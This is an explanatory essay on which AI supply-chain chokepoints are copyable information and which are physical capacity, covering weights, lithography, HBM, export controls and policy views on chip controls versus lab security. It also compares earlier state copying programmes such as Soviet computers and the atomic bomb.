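# Which AI compute chokepoints are information and which are physical, and why the difference matters

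## How AI computing power is made, and what in it can be copied

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. For advanced models, it comes almost entirely from specialised chips in large data centres, and very few companies can make those chips or the machines used to produce them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and weapons uses) on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list.

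A chokepoint is an input to advanced AI that few suppliers control and that others cannot readily replace. A lever is a chokepoint that a government uses, or could use, to limit who builds or runs advanced AI. The United States and its allies have used several chokepoints as levers against China since 2019. These inputs differ in how easily they can be copied. A spy with the right access can copy a trained model overnight, but a complete set of blueprints for a chip factory would not by itself produce a single chip. Most inputs lie somewhere between these two cases, and seeing where requires knowing how chips are made.

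### From chip design to trained model

A chip begins as a layout, a file that gives the position of every transistor and wire. Engineers decide what the circuits should do, and electronic design automation software helps them turn that into the layout. Two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, lead the market for this software, which the think tank MacroPolo counts among the industry's chokepoints. Nvidia leads in chip design. Its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, the research group Epoch AI estimates, and Google's and Amazon's own chips supply much of the rest. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has joined Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Google in designing custom AI chips, according to Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*. None of these companies runs a factory for its AI chips, so they send their layouts to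 a firm that does.

That firm turns the layout into a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced chip needs dozens of them. The leading chipmakers make most of their advanced masks in-house, so masks rarely appear as a separate step in the supply chain.

Lithography uses light to project a pattern from a mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths of light. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines send 193-nanometre light through a layer of water to sharpen the image. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines, the next generation, use 13.5-nanometre light. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company to have developed a commercial EUV machine, and it holds 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Chipmakers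 name each generation of manufacturing, or node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. A factory can reach the 7 nm node with immersion DUV by exposing one layer several times, but Low and colleagues judge that China cannot effectively go further without EUV.

Fabrication repeats the exposure for each layer, and between exposures other machines deposit, etch and clean material, for hundreds of steps in total. The manufacturer earns money only from chips that work well enough to sell, and their share of the chips on a wafer is called the yield. Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*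 (2026).

SMIC's third place overstates its position in advanced chips, because the ranking covers both old and new kinds of chip. Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share at advanced nodes at about 90%. TSMC began production at 7 nm in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm, while 7 nm was still China's most advanced node in June 2026. Nodes more advanced than 7 nm brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to company figures reported by the Korean journalist 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*.

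A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) places stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Three companies dominate the HBM market. South Korea's SK hynix took 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

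Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory on a common base. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, while ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China are the large companies in packaging generally. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before a finished AI chip ships, and that packaging happens roughly 8 weeks before, by which time the memory has to be on hand. Memory has been the tighter constraint. The four chip designers that Epoch AI tracked used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, but all three HBM makers are effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to equip them.

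The finished chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Of the compute added since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Data centres need electricity, but no single company dominates its supply because power markets are regional. In January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

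Training is the last stage. For weeks or months, the chips adjust the numbers inside a model, called weights, until its outputs are good. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of model capability in November 2026 without owning most of the world's chips. OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

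### Information, know-how and physical capacity

This chain involves three kinds of things. Copyable information is anything that can be saved to a file and used in full by anyone with a copy, such as model weights or a chip layout. Physical capacity consists of machines, factories, materials, chips and power, each unit of which can be in only one place at a time. Tacit know-how is skill that people and organisations have but documents do not fully capture, such as an engineer's sense of why a batch of wafers has gone wrong.

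Economists draw a related distinction between rival and non-rival goods. A loaf of bread is rival because if one person eats it, nobody else can. A bread recipe is non-rival because any number of people can use it at once. A thief who takes the loaf leaves the baker without it, but a thief who photographs the recipe leaves the baker still able to use it and perhaps unaware of the theft. No one can get the recipe back in any useful sense, and one photograph can supply a thousand other bakeries.

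AI chips are physical objects. Each chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and a government can count chips and refuse to license their sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual case for governing AI through compute, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because training needs large sites that use a lot of power, excludable because sellers can deny access to chips, and quantifiable because engineers can measure the calculations that chips perform.

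Know-how fits the scheme less well. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, groups it with algorithms as much harder to control than compute. Egan's example is that many observers believe the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how for its R1 model, either through distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) or through informal conversations at Silicon Valley parties. But SK hynix told investors in 2026 that its lead in yield, quality and customer trust "cannot be replicated in a short period of time".

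Probably both are right about their own cases. An idea that an engineer can explain at a party depends little on tacit knowledge. Running a memory factory well takes years of practice to learn, and a skilled engineer can teach others without losing the skill but can work in only one factory at a time. SK hynix had an obvious reason to flatter itself, and Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21% to 33% in the quarter before the claim appeared in the press. But Samsung's recovery is weak evidence about what a newcomer could do, because Samsung is among the most experienced memory makers in the world.

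### A file and a machine

Unlike physical computing capacity, a model's weights can be copied in hours. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in 8 bits (one byte). That fits on a portable drive. Sending the file's 8 trillion bits over a line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Storing the weights at 16 bits per parameter would double both the size and the time.

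Running the copy takes hardware, though not much by a state's standards. The standard version of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirteen of them have just enough memory to hold the weights. At tens of thousands of dollars each, the chips for one working copy would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, plus some extra for the memory the model needs while it runs. Serving millions of users would take many more chips.

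An EUV machine weighs about 180 tons and has over 100,000 components, and ASML relies on a network of 5,100 suppliers. MacroPolo puts the price above $150 million and the building time at 18 months. A full set of engineering drawings might well fit on the same portable drive as the model, but anyone who had them would still need to make or buy every component, to tolerances that few firms can meet, and assemble them into a machine that works all day in a factory. Each additional machine would need all the components again, whereas another copy of the model's weights costs only the price of a drive.

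### A test for sorting the inputs

The test for whether a chokepoint is information or physical is how much time, money and equipment a rival would still need to gain the capability if it obtained every relevant file tonight. The table applies this test to nine inputs. Its time spans are rough judgements, except the one for EUV, which follows the forecast by Low and colleagues that China will not have commercial-scale machines until the late 2030s.

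| Input | What the files give | What is still missing | Remaining gap | Main kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole model | Chips and power to run it | Hours to days for a rival with suitable chips | Copyable information |
| Training methods | Code, settings, recipes for data | Compute for a training run; staff who can rescue a failing one | Months, plus the cost of the run | Copyable information, some know-how |
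| Chip designs | The full layout | A factory at the right node | Months with such a factory, years without | Copyable information that needs physical capacity |
| Design software | Working programs | Updates, vendor support, a factory's technical data | Days at first; wider as the copy ages | Copyable information |
| Lithography tools | Drawings and control software | Optics, light sources, suppliers, assembly skill | A decade or more for commercial EUV | Physical capacity and know-how |
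| Yield | Process recipes | Matching machines, trial production, experienced staff | Months to years | Know-how, part copyable information |
| HBM | Stack designs and recipes | Memory factories, bonding tools, experience | Years | Physical capacity and know-how |
| Finished chips | Nothing that computes | The chips | As long as it takes to buy, smuggle or make them; tens of thousands of dollars each | Physical capacity |
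| Energy | Almost nothing | Power stations, grid connections | Years for new supply | Physical capacity |

Almost every row in the table combines information with physical constraints, and yield is the clearest example. A process recipe is a list of temperatures, gas flows, exposure doses and times, and a spy can copy all of it. But two machines of the same model behave slightly differently, and a recipe that suits one factory will spoil wafers in another until engineers have adjusted it, often by methods that nobody wrote down.

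A chip layout is mixed in another way, because designers draw it to the rules of a particular factory's process. A rival whose best factory works at 7 nm cannot make chips from a 3 nm layout. It would have to redesign the chip and accept one that is slower or uses more power. Even the weights, which are the closest thing to pure information in the table, are useless without chips.

The question about files does not measure how easily physical things can be moved. The items at the bottom of the table differ in this respect, since a smuggler can carry AI chips in a suitcase but cannot move a power station. The question also covers only theft, and a rival may be able to make progress without stealing any files. Distillation needs only a model's outputs. Legitimate research also closes some of the gap, because the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months,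 according to the estimate Egan uses.

### Export controls since 2019

An export control is a law that forbids companies from sending listed goods, software or technical information abroad without a government licence. Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the item, the buyer, the country or the intended use. People usually evade these controls through diversion, which means moving the goods to a buyer or country that the rules exclude, often through a third country.

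The relevant controls on China began in 2019, when the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine. No EUV machine has entered China since, according to Low and colleagues. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which it defined by performance, and of equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and extended them to HBM in December 2024.

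In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls well beyond China with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which capped exports of compute to most countries. The framework would also have required licences to export the weights of the most capable unpublished models, a rare attempt to directly control a part of the supply chain that can be copied. The Trump administration rescinded it that May. Ansari points out that the chip export rules depend on knowing who uses a chip after it is sold and on catching diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

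China has never fully lost access to older lithography tools. It imported about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024. Successive rounds of export controls then blocked many of the advanced models and limited which Chinese factories could import the rest, but in June 2026 China could still get one immersion DUV model, ASML's NXT:1980Di. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to end that access.

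## Three views on which levers will last

The MATCH Act would be worth the diplomatic friction it would cause only if Chinese firms could not soon replace the machines it denied them. Analysts disagree about whether they could, and about which levers will still work in five or ten years. Some would rely on hardware, because nobody can copy it. Others would secure the AI companies first, because a lead in chips helps little if a rival can steal the models trained on them. A third group expects neither kind of lever to last. These positions overlap, since most people who worry about theft also want chip controls. The three groups disagree mainly about what to protect first and how much time each control would gain.

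### Relying on hardware

The claim that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, which Ansari restated in 2026, comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper has 19 authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Its core argument can be put in four steps:

1. The most capable models need very large amounts of compute.
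2. Governments can detect that compute, deny it to people and measure it, and only a few firms make the chips.
3. Data, algorithms and trained models are "easily shareable, non-rivalrous intangible goods", which makes them inherently difficult to control.
4. A government that wants to influence who builds advanced AI should therefore act on compute.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023, so an inspector looking for large training runs would have had a fairly short list to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that waste heat gives such sites a distinctive thermal signature, and that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city.

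A government could still try to hide a large cluster. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that China might put one at an aluminium smelter or near a big hydroelectric dam, where heavy power use would look normal. Ansari complains more generally that current policies assume hardware controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

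Denying people compute is simpler than denying them ideas. Whoever holds a chip can keep everyone else off it, if necessary by disconnecting it. An operator that finds hackers using its chips can remove them and recover all its computing power, whereas the owner of a stolen file can't be sure of recovering every copy. To show how hard it is to restrict ideas, Sastry and colleagues cite the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. They also worry that rules about information would mainly bind people who obey the law, giving foreign thieves an advantage.

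They score compute against the other ingredients of AI on each property:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are judgements, and those in the last column are less bleak than the third step of the argument implies. A trained model rates "medium" for excludability, presumably because a company can keep its weights private as long as its security holds. But Sastry and colleagues accept that hackers or insiders could steal even an unreleased model and then run it on fairly little compute. They take this as a reason to regulate earlier, during training, when the activity is too large to miss.

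Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the same reasoning further for a different purpose in *The Closing Window*. Barnett wants governments, including those of the United States and China, to keep the option of jointly restraining AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells), while a few are enough to run it. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips and in many saved checkpoints. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner might delete every copy and still be unable to prove this to a rival. Barnett concludes that control has to come before training, through control of hardware.

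Barnett calls the concentration of chipmaking in a few firms "a governance asset that should be actively preserved". The paper recommends controls that would allow exports of chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspection later, and it favours selling small buyers access to remote data centres instead of chips. Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave a handful of factories is considerably easier than finding those already sold.

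Enforcement might ultimately depend on force. Barnett, citing *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, says that states might have to disrupt AI development by military means in extreme cases. Such a threat is of some use against a data centre, which stays in one place, but of very little use against a file that somebody has already copied.

For people who care mainly about competition with China, another reason to favour hardware is that compute remains useful after training. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a podcast interview from about the end of 2024, host Jordan Schneider discussed whether espionage would make export controls obsolete with Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*. Heim argued that a shortage of chips holds back a whole industry. A company that can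 serve 1 million users instead of 10 million collects less data and earns less money for its next model. It also runs fewer of the experiments that produce many new methods. As AI systems take over more of the research, a company with ten times the compute has in effect ten times the staff. Stealing a model does not provide the data, revenue or research capacity that come from having more compute.

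Harithas also argues that if the largest training runs need millions of GPUs by 2030, a country that relies on smuggled chips, weaker export models and domestic production will eventually fall short. On this view, the aim of the controls is to make entry so expensive that such patchwork strategies "collapse under their own weight", "not to create a perfect embargo". A few thousand smuggled chips do not refute this argument, so it is more robust than critics sometimes allow, but it depends on a forecast that the best models will keep needing more chips.

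Schneider doubted that any organisation could keep all its secrets from China indefinitely, and cited Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that gave Beijing access to American phone calls. If Schneider is right, a policy that depends on perfect secrecy will fail, and the United States would do better to direct research towards areas where its larger supply of compute gives it a lasting advantage.

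But hardware controls need secrecy too. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee in 2026, Feith of the Hudson Institute calls compute "China's principal chokepoint". Feith wants to close five routes around American controls: buying, renting, smuggling, stealing and building. Buying and smuggling involve finished chips, and renting involves chips that never leave a foreign data centre. But a state that wants to build its own chips will look for designs, processes and experienced people, so Feith counts TSMC and ASML among the companies that need protection from spies.

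### Guarding information first

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND warned that a thief who obtained a model's weights would have "direct access to the crown jewels" of the developer's work. The weights are the product of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and compute. RAND also set out several levels of security and what each would involve. The case for putting such security ahead of other measures has five steps:

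1. A state wants chips mainly for the models that they train and run.
2. The weights of a model contain the results of its training, and they fit in a file.
3. A rival with too few chips to train a leading model may have plenty to run a stolen one.
4. AI companies cannot at present keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.
5. Without better security, then, chip controls hold the rival back only until it steals what it could not train.

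Heim accepts much of this despite being a lead author of the paper that makes the case for compute. Heim said on ChinaTalk that training may take tens of thousands of GPUs, but the result "is just a file", and anyone who obtains it can reduce or even bypass the need for those GPUs. Heim was as worried about methods as about weights, and called new ideas "compute multipliers". A method that halves the compute for a training run is worth as much to a laboratory as doubling its chips, and an engineer may be able to explain it in conversation. Heim said that "this IP leakage completely undermines American export controls."

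Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has been the bluntest advocate of the fourth step. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he complained that AI companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" and not with "key national defense projects". He thought they could barely keep out amateurs, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. Even if the theft of GPT-4 didn't matter, he argued, better security couldn't wait for a model that did, because companies were already developing the algorithmic secrets behind such a model. A thief could steal those secrets years before there were any weights worth stealing.

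Former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar message on 21 July 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, as saying that if you are China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies. The White House had told security agencies to help protect American AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

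In August, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) called American counterintelligence "outdated and outmatched". The committee complained that agencies measure their success by investigations, indictments and prosecutions, all of which come after the damage. That approach protects model weights particularly poorly, because convicting someone for copying them does not undo the copying.

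Feith compares today's AI companies with the Manhattan Project, arguing that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet spies penetrated the project and that the companies are much more open. Their employees travel, change jobs and publish, and AI companies also work with contractors and cloud providers. Feith asks the government to help the companies guard against hacking, disloyal insiders and distillation. Distillation makes secrecy especially hard because a company that sells access to a model has to show customers the model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in November, finding that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

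Successful chip controls may also encourage theft. Mahmood (2026), testifying for the America First Policy Institute, told another House committee that China's weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors push it towards illegitimate means. If so, each tightening of the chip supply makes a stolen model more valuable to China, which gives it a stronger motive to steal from AI companies that the government has left poorly guarded.

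Strong security would slow AI companies down, and it might not work. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that keeping weights from foreign states would take "a level of security never seen before". Schneider objected on ChinaTalk that security clearances would shrink companies' hiring pool, which includes many people from China, and that researchers learn less when they cannot compare experiments. Heim agreed that full secrecy would slow research, but thought companies could start with cheap measures and strengthen their defenses against outsiders while still sharing information openly among staff.

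Few of these people would give up chip controls in exchange for better security. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the July hearing that private companies had become targets for spies, and he also called for much tougher enforcement against chip smuggling. The argument for guarding information first is best read as one about priorities. It holds even if chip controls are useful, as long as they are worth much less while the models are easy to steal.

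### Expecting neither to last

The most radical view is that other countries will eventually copy both the information and the machines, though the machines will take longer. The manufacturing version of this view is that people elsewhere can learn the skills behind a lithography machine or a memory factory. A determined state can pay for the failures, train the engineers and let them learn on older equipment. Export controls may even help that state, because a factory that cannot buy the foreign machine has to buy the domestic one and work with its makers until it runs properly.

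Chinese commentary presents the result as settled. Xiang Ligang, an industry analyst quoted in the state newspaper *Global Times*, calls self-reliance "an unstoppable trend" whether the United States tightens or eases its controls (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Xiang says chip design, equipment, packaging and materials are all growing together, and expects much bigger breakthroughs within three years.

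Makers of chip machinery outside the United States have made a narrower argument. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, describes how Washington pressed Japan and the Netherlands to stop their companies from servicing machines already in Chinese factories. The companies replied that Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would quickly take over the work. China would then depend less on foreign suppliers, they argued, and those suppliers would no longer see how Chinese factories used the machines or how fast the factories were improving.

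The toolmakers earn money from servicing, so they had an interest in this conclusion. Rhodium concluded nearly the opposite, that continued foreign support was helping SMIC improve its process and shortening the delay that controls were meant to cause.

Xiang says China will replace foreign technology at the same speed whatever Washington does, while the toolmakers say controls speed up replacement. If Xiang is right, controls still deny China good chips in the meantime, so only the toolmakers' claim is a direct argument against controls. Rhodium reports that American policy had come to treat faster Chinese self-reliance as "a given, and an implicitly accepted cost". The policy's defenders were betting that China would still progress more slowly without foreign help than with it.

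A state might also get past a chokepoint without reproducing the technology behind it. Harithas warns against assuming that China must move from DUV to EUV because everyone else did. In the 1980s, many engineers thought optical lithography was near its limit, and IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-rays to replace it, but optical methods kept improving. China became the leading maker of electric cars without first mastering the combustion engine. Harithas does not predict that China will repeat this in chips, and notes that it could invest heavily in the wrong approaches. Still, the examples suggest that a forecast of how long the EUV chokepoint will last should consider alternatives to EUV as well as attempts to copy it.

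The other version of this position is about software. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from the London think tank, argues that developers increasingly improve models through more efficient algorithms and better design, not only more computing power. It adds that high demand makes smuggling lucrative, and that countries benefit from AI by using it, often in smaller models that don't need the best chips. On this view, chips are not a permanent chokepoint, and "any single point of control will be circumvented."

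Efficiency gains gradually undermine chip controls meant to keep a particular capability out of a rival's reach, but they don't necessarily erase a lead. Suppose that one country has 10 units of compute, its rival has 1, and some dangerous capability needs 10. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The rival would reach the capability in about 25 months at the slowest rate and in just under seven at the fastest. But if both countries use the same methods, the leader can by then do what would once have taken 100 units, so it keeps its tenfold advantage.

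Rhodium relies on the second half of this reasoning when it calls algorithmic progress a complement to compute rather than a replacement, since companies with more chips use the same methods to build still better models. Heim likewise said on ChinaTalk that any given capability becomes easier to obtain over time. Efficiency is a bigger problem for Barnett, who wants to keep dangerous capabilities from everybody. *The Closing Window* begins by relying on hardware, but it rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse and says that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well.

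Chatham House would keep controls, combining limits on training compute with restrictions on what people can ask of advanced models and checks on who uses them through the cloud, because getting around all three would be harder than getting around one. This is sensible, but two of the three depend on knowing where large amounts of compute are and who is using them. Much of the system would therefore weaken if chips became as hard to control as the article suggests.

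### The questions that divide them

Some of the disagreement comes from a difference in goals, between keeping ahead of China and keeping a dangerous model from everyone. Much of the rest is about six questions of fact.

1. **Are plans enough without skill?** If they are, a spy can undo a control on machines almost as easily as one on model weights. Miller asked on ChinaTalk whether new algorithms were like recipes that anyone could follow or depended on tacit knowledge. Heim answered that stolen ASML blueprints would not be enough to build the machines, because technicians learn much of the work from one another, but that this might matter less in AI, a much younger field.

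2. **What does a thief gain from stolen weights?** A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, and its new owner needs chips to offer it to many users. These facts favour hardware controls. The theft matters far more if the thief can keep improving the model, or if the model can do AI research itself. Barnett expects models of that kind to drive rapid progress just by running, without another large training run.

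3. **How quickly can a state reproduce the machines and reach good yields?** Low and colleagues expect China to lack commercial-scale EUV machines until the late 2030s. Xiang already considers the gap with the international frontier "no longer wide". A control that lasts more than a decade could shape the whole period in which states adopt advanced AI, while one that lasts three years might not repay the trouble it causes with allies.

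4. **How much compute comes from smuggling and renting?** CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The Chinese figure left out smuggled chips, because they were too hard to count, and did not cover chips that Chinese companies used through foreign clouds. National totals can also mislead, since China may need only enough chips in one place for one company to compete. Harithas thought that it could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, with about 100,000 GPUs.

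5. **Who will run short of electricity?** Feith credits China with enormous energy resources, and a single large American AI campus can now draw a gigawatt or more. If the United States has chips that it cannot power while China has power to spare, the American lead in chips is worth less than the count suggests. China could make up for less efficient chips by running more of them, provided that it can make or buy enough.

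6. **Do controls bring replacement forward?** The relevant comparison is between the date on which China could do without foreign technology under controls and the date on which it would have done so anyway. If controls bring that date forward, the United States gives up future influence for an advantage now, which might still be a good bargain if the next few years of AI matter most. Only one of the two dates will ever be observable, so any answer has to rest on comparisons with other industries and on what Chinese companies bought before and after each round of controls.

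## Whether stolen plans are enough: earlier state programmes

Several earlier state programmes can be used to test Heim's view that a thief with ASML's blueprints still could not build ASML's machines. The Soviet Union copied American computers and the American atomic bomb, Pakistan copied European centrifuges, and China spent decades trying to match foreign jet engines. Each state had plans or working examples to copy. Pakistan and the Soviet bomb programme succeeded within about a decade, China's engine makers took around thirty years, and Soviet computing never caught up.

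### Soviet computers

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union chose to model its next family of computers, Ryad, on IBM's System/360, a range of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), a proven design would save years of development, and compatible machines could use IBM's large library of software. Some Soviets found the idea degrading, but the CIA thought it sound.

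The Soviet Union could easily get IBM System/360 computers to study, but had difficulty making the parts. Western governments had approved the export of some 360s to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them, and spies may have obtained others along with their documentation. But in 1967 Soviet factories did not mass-produce integrated circuits or the multilayer boards that hold them, and Soviet magnetic discs were at an early stage of development.

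Soviet planners apparently hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975. The CIA calculated that even 3,000 of the simpler models would need 50 to 60 million integrated circuits. The country had made 30 to 40 million in 1972, and the armed forces also wanted the higher-quality ones. By 1973 the programme was at least three years late, and the CIA expected a few hundred machines in 1975. One mid-sized Ryad cost about $1.24 million at the official exchange rate, roughly five times the price of its IBM counterpart.

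Ryads reached customers about seven to eight years after the IBM models they imitated, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). Allowing for quality, quantity and price would add about four years to that lag. By the time the first Ryads were in use, IBM had moved on to its System/370. The Soviet Union copied that too, with the same delay.

Chips followed a similar course. Soviet copies of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals, and engineers had to adapt the designs to Soviet fabrication processes. Western and Japanese firms shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Low output made it harder for Soviet factories to improve. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to volume, since a factory that makes millions of chips soon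 learns which steps are ruining them. In a Big Think interview, Chris Miller points to American chipmakers' vast civilian market. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* also describes Soviet components falling behind foreign ones at a growing pace.

Even a complete factory did not always help. A Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union a plant in Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, which the military valued because it resists radiation, and supplied enough documentation to build duplicates. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5% of its rated output for that period. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese firm abandoned plated-wire memory in 1976, the year it handed over the plant.

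Soviet spies supplied their country's factories with a great deal of stolen technical information. In 1981 French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, who handed over 4,000 documents on the theft of Western technology. Gus Weiss, who read them at the White House, recalls in *The Farewell Dossier* that the KGB's technology branch had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection targets. Yet Weiss also cites Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, Roald Sagdeev, who wrote in 1994 that Soviet computing and microelectronics had trailed the West by 15 years.

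A US National Academies panel reviewed the Farewell papers in its 1987 report, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*. The panel thought that taking apart a sample of a product such as a dense memory chip was generally unproductive, because the ability to copy it depended more on the manufacturing process than on anything visible in the device. American firms that opened factories abroad needed considerable time to duplicate their own products, even with every process detail and all the equipment. The panel placed the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technologies and did not see the gap closing. It suspected that copying might have preserved the gap by tying Soviet industry to Western equipment that was going out of date.

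Machines seem to have been more useful than documents. According to the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment in about a decade, largely explaining why its lag in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years to 4–6. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had reason to stress the damage, but the CIA gave the same range for microprocessors that year. Both estimates probably make Soviet industry look more advanced than it was, because they measure the lag by the first working copy and ignore how few copies followed. The National Academies panel also worried about what it called keystone equipment, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because a few such machines help a factory make large quantities of other things.

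The Soviet armed forces still got computers despite all this. The CIA believed that the country had enough for high-priority projects that needed only small numbers, and that everyone else faced shortages.

### The Soviet bomb

People who think stolen plans are enough usually cite the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942, according to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*. In June 1945 he handed over a description of the American plutonium bomb, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a close copy.

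Estimates of the time this saved are fairly close. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put it at between one and two years in a 1950 interview, reported in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov also thought it was one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), while History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years. Soviet physicists had a reason to play down the spies' help, because they took pride in their own work. When former intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s, the scientists published secret records to show how many problems they had solved themselves. But Dean had no such motive, and the estimates are consistent with what the CIA expected. One or two more years would have put the first Soviet test in 1950 or 1951, and the CIA had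 predicted in 1946 that the bomb might arrive between 1950 and 1953.

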